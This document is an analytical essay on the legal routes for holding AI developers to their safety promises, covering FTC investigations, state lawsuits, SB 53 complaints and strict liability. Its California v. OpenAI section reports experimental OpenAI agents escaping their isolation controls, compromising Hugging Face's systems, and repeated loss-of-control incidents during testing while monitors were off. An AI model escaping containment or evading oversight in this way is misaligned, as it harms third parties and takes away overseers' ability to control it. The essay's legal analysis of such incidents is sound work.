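A developer can leave a promise out of its safety framework, but consumer protection law covers nearly everything it tells the public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. On 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to a source who spoke to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The source also said the agency planned to make top executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). A demand for documents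 doesn't mean that either company broke the law, and there was no sign of a finding by early December.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order regulating the company's later conduct and fine the company for violating it. In 2012 the FTC finalised an order against Facebook over privacy promises that it said the company had broken. Facebook paid no fine then, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. An FTC order could similarly make a developer's safety assurances enforceable by fines, though this would take years.

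States have their own consumer protection laws. The Florida Attorney General's Office announced a suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. A group of other states sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands. These suits are about the product's effects on its users, so they affect research only indirectly.

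Public nuisance law lets officials act against someone who substantially and unreasonably interferes with a right the public shares, such as the use of a clean river, even if that person made no misleading statement. California counties and cities used it against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies agreed to pay $305 million, but the case took 19 years. Courts elsewhere have been wary of applying the law more broadly. In 2021, for example, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioids.

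A false statement about safety may cost a company the most under securities law. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges that, after a fatal crash, it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. Anthropic's share offering exposes it to similar claims. Investors who bought in the offering can sue over a materially false statement in the filing without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The offering raised $81.3 billion, which is about 980 million shares at $83 each. If such a statement came to light and the shares fell from $83 to $63 as a result, the buyers' losses could reach nearly $20 billion.

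Money recovered under securities law would go to investors, not to anyone the model had harmed. Investors would have no claim if a safety failure hurt the public but didn't affect the share price. The law can still help the public learn what developers tell investors, such as Anthropic's disclosure that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.

| Law | Who may sue or act | What they must show | Penalty or remedy | Status in early December 2026 |
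|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | The developer broke its framework, missed a required report or misled people about catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January |
| RAISE Act | New York's attorney general | Much the same as in California | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The developer failed in its duties under the Act | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Fines possible since August |
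| Federal consumer protection law | The FTC | A practice that is likely to mislead consumers, or that unfairly causes them substantial harm | Usually an order, then fines for breaking it | Anthropic and OpenAI under investigation |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | The attorney general, some local prosecutors, and private parties who lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or misleading business practice | Court orders and repayment; public prosecutors can also seek $2,500 per violation | Suits pending |
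| Public nuisance | Public officials, or private parties with a special injury | Substantial, unreasonable interference with a public right | An order to remove the danger or pay for its removal | California's suit pending |
| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission and investors | A false or misleading statement that matters to investors | Fines and compensation for investors' losses | Applies to Anthropic's share offering |

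### California v. OpenAI

California sued OpenAI's nonprofit and its for-profit company in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, bringing consumer protection and public nuisance claims. No court has ruled on the state's allegations. But OpenAI has acknowledged that its experimental models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The two sides disagree mainly about whether OpenAI misled people and whether it endangered the public.

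OpenAI had said that it monitored its models closely and tested them in environments secure enough to keep them from causing damage outside. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that these statements were misleading because the company knew its safeguards were inadequate. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI has admitted that its reasoning monitors weren't running on these tests. This could be strong evidence for the state, because it seems to contradict the company's alleged assurance of constant oversight.

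A weaker allegation is that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from the models it was testing. Testers often have to do this, because they can't measure how well a model could attack a computer if it refuses to try. The practice makes a secure test environment more important, but it isn't evidence of deception.

The complaint says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI may have had no duty to publish the others, but the gap would be more damaging if the company had presented the 27 as a complete list. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran, or how many of the incidents were as serious as the one in July.

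California is asking a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and remove the alleged danger. It also wants penalties, restitution and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the total for the two defendants would be $400,000, or about four minutes of OpenAI's sales. If the court counted each of a million misled users (an invented figure), the maximum would be $5 billion. California courts have sometimes counted violations broadly. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge had counted individual brochures and other communications.

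The nuisance claim may be harder to win. Hugging Face is a private company, and it reported that the intruders accessed five customer datasets. California therefore has to show a danger to the public that goes well beyond the damage in July. It argues that anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet could be next. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the attorney general's office says the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

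In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions or goals. Neither point answers the claim that OpenAI's earlier assurances misled people. But the first point matters for safety, because an order against OpenAI alone could slow its research while less careful rivals carry on.

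The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's cooperation. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with already public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. SB 53 depends on the same office getting evidence from developers, so a court's view of this dispute could affect later cases under that law.

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53's penalty section allows only fines, whereas the other two laws let a judge order changes. A judge could, for instance, require OpenAI to monitor every test of a dangerous model. That would affect its research before there is any product to regulate, which few of the other legal routes can do.

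Private groups are trying something similar. On 12 November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's xAI. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm. Suing all five avoids the problem of restraining only one developer. But the nonprofits must show that they themselves lost money or property. California's highest court made this easier in 2023, when it ruled that an organisation can qualify by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission. If the nonprofits can show such a loss, they will have the standing that most people lack to hold a developer to its word.

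### The Midas Project's complaints

The Midas Project, the nonprofit that tracked the Seoul promises, accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. An early complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required extra safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, though it admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Such ambiguity can help a developer defend itself against complaints that it broke its own rules.

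The later, simpler complaint concerns risk tiers. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code. In it, OpenAI said it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the documents accompanying these releases contain no tiers.

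OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with SB 53. It did assess the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyber risk. But according to the Midas Project, that framework includes no assessment for loss of control, which is what happened in July. If OpenAI assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, it may have kept its promise to assign them, but SB 53 separately requires developers to publish summaries of the risk assessments they make under their frameworks.

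If each missing tier counted as a violation, three releases with four categories each would make 12 violations, with a maximum penalty of $12 million. If each release counted once, the maximum would be $3 million. There was no sign of an official finding either way by early December. The attorney general's office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring whether AI companies follow California law, but didn't say whether it was looking at this complaint.

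### Do companies promise less when promises count?

Penalizing companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to make fewer. Since 2004, for example, California has required commercial websites to post a privacy policy and follow it, but has left most of the content to the company. Because companies could comply while promising very little, many posted long policies that gave them broad rights over their users' data.

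OpenAI offers a closer test because it kept its Preparedness Framework and wrote a separate framework for regulators. Most of the comparison below comes from Not For Private Gain.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping development | Required if a model reaches critical capability in biology and chemistry, cyber or AI research | No such requirement |
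| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who judges the risks | An internal Safety Advisory Group | No such role for the group |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely left out |
| Loss of control | No assessment | One of four risk categories |
| Harmful manipulation | No assessment | One of four risk categories |

Not For Private Gain calls the new framework "watered-down" and says it casts doubt on OpenAI's commitment to everything it left out. The timing fits this view, since OpenAI published the new framework three months after the Midas Project accused it of breaking the earlier, broader one. The biggest omission is the promise to stop developing a model that has become too dangerous, which would also be the most expensive promise to keep. The new framework also largely doesn't cover models that OpenAI is still testing internally,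 and the attack on Hugging Face began with such models.

On a more favourable reading, OpenAI has made fewer promises but given outsiders more power over them. Its four risk categories match those in the EU Code, so it probably took them from there instead of choosing whatever suited it. Two of them add to what the Preparedness Framework covers. Anthropic also uses separate documents. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go further.

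The public can be better off with fewer promises if companies keep a larger share of them. If a company makes 20 voluntary promises and keeps half, roughly the rate among the White House signatories, the public gets ten kept promises. If the threat of a penalty raises the rate to 90%, the public gets more as long as the company still makes at least 12 promises, since 90% of 12 is 10.8 and 90% of 11 is only 9.9. But this assumes that all promises are equally valuable. A promise to stop development may be worth more to the public than all the others combined, and a company's lawyers will presumably try hardest to remove the expensive promises.

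The favourable reading also depends on OpenAI keeping its narrower promises, and the missing tiers are a bad start. But the broader framework hasn't been very reliable either. OpenAI had said it would write safeguards for models with critical capabilities before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI labelled Astra "critical" for cyber without having updated the document. OpenAI announced in August that it would update it. I think the new framework is weaker on stopping development and on internal testing, but modestly stronger on loss of control if California makes OpenAI follow it.

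OpenAI may not be able to separate the two documents cleanly. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the attorney general could argue that the Preparedness Framework also counts. Latham & Watkins lists the internal use of models among the topics a framework must cover, so saying too little about internal use is risky. The Unfair Competition Law applies to misleading statements in any document. California's suit already alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies.

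Lawsuits might also make companies less candid about danger. The nonprofits' complaint quotes warnings from the companies' leaders, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". Lawyers might advise other chief executives not to give such estimates. Even a promise to slow down can be legally risky. Users in Florida and California have accused four developers of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

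Lawmakers can limit this effect by requiring certain promises. The EU Code does this in more detail than SB 53, although companies can decline to sign it, as Meta did. California could, for example, require developers to state the conditions under which they would stop training. A company could still set the threshold very high, but it would have to do so publicly.

### Nobody has to benefit

A developer could obey all these laws and still do research that helps nobody but its shareholders. Suppose it publishes a good framework, follows it, reports every incident and describes its risks honestly, but its model puts 100,000 people out of work. The attorney general would have no grounds to act under SB 53. The state can enforce OpenAI's mission through charity law and the restructuring agreements, but those apply only to OpenAI.

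The California Legislature was fairly open about the limited aims of *California SB 53* (2025). It stated that it intended "to create more transparency" and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. A separate section on CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster to support safe, ethical and equitable AI, comes closest to steering research towards public benefit. That section takes effect only if the legislature funds it, and it gives nobody a claim against a private developer.

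This restraint makes sense because a law requiring research to "benefit humanity" would leave an official to decide which projects qualify, and a new administration could change the answer, as happened with federal research grants in 2025. A court can more easily decide whether OpenAI assigned a risk tier than whether GPT-6 Astra made people's lives better.

### Paying for harm without a broken promise

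Strict liability would make developers pay for the harm they cause, whether or not they had promised to prevent it, and victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) compares it to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner is responsible for anyone it hurts, even if the owner took precautions. A company couldn't reduce its liability by promising less, which is an advantage over SB 53.

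The rule can also encourage precautions that regulators wouldn't think of. If a developer could spend $20 million to reduce the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%, the precaution would prevent an average of $50 million in damage (0.5% of $10 billion). A developer that had to pay for the accident would therefore take the precaution, even if nobody outside the company knew about it.

Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, partly because a company can't pay more than it has. If the developer in this example could pay only $2 billion, the precaution would save it just $10 million on average, so it would do better to take the risk. It would need to be able to pay at least $4 billion to have a financial reason to take the precaution. Anthropic and OpenAI can probably pay for a $10 billion accident, but not for the worst disasters they warn about. Insurance might not cover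 these either. The nonprofits' complaint cites a warning in Anthropic's filing that even the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the risk of a catastrophe.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award extra damages when an AI system caused limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. Developers would pay for some of the uninsurable risk while they still had the money. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify, but a jury would have to estimate how likely a disaster had been, and even experts disagree about that.

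Another drawback Kahn mentions is that developers of open-source AI might stop publishing their models' weights if they had to pay for harm that other people caused with them. That would reduce some dangers, but it would also take away models that universities and small companies use. Kahn also thinks that strict liability could push AI companies into their customers' businesses. If Anthropic had to pay for mistakes that a hospital made with Claude, it might prefer to run the medical service itself and control how people used the model. Strict liability could then give more power to the companies it was supposed to restrain.

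Europe is about to try a limited version. EU product liability rules will cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product won't have to prove that the maker was careless. The rules exempt free open-source software developed outside a business, which avoids part of Kahn's objection. But they protect only individuals and apply only to products on the market, so they wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, a company attacked by experimental models during a test.

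Strict liability could also discourage research that would help people. Suppose a project would bring the public $100 million in benefits and cause $30 million in harm. The developer expects to earn only $20 million after its other costs, because most of the benefit goes to patients and to rivals who copy the method. If the developer must pay for all the harm, it would lose $10 million, so it cancels the project, even though the public would have gained $70 million overall. A government could cover the loss with a grant, but someone would first have to estimate how much good the project would do.
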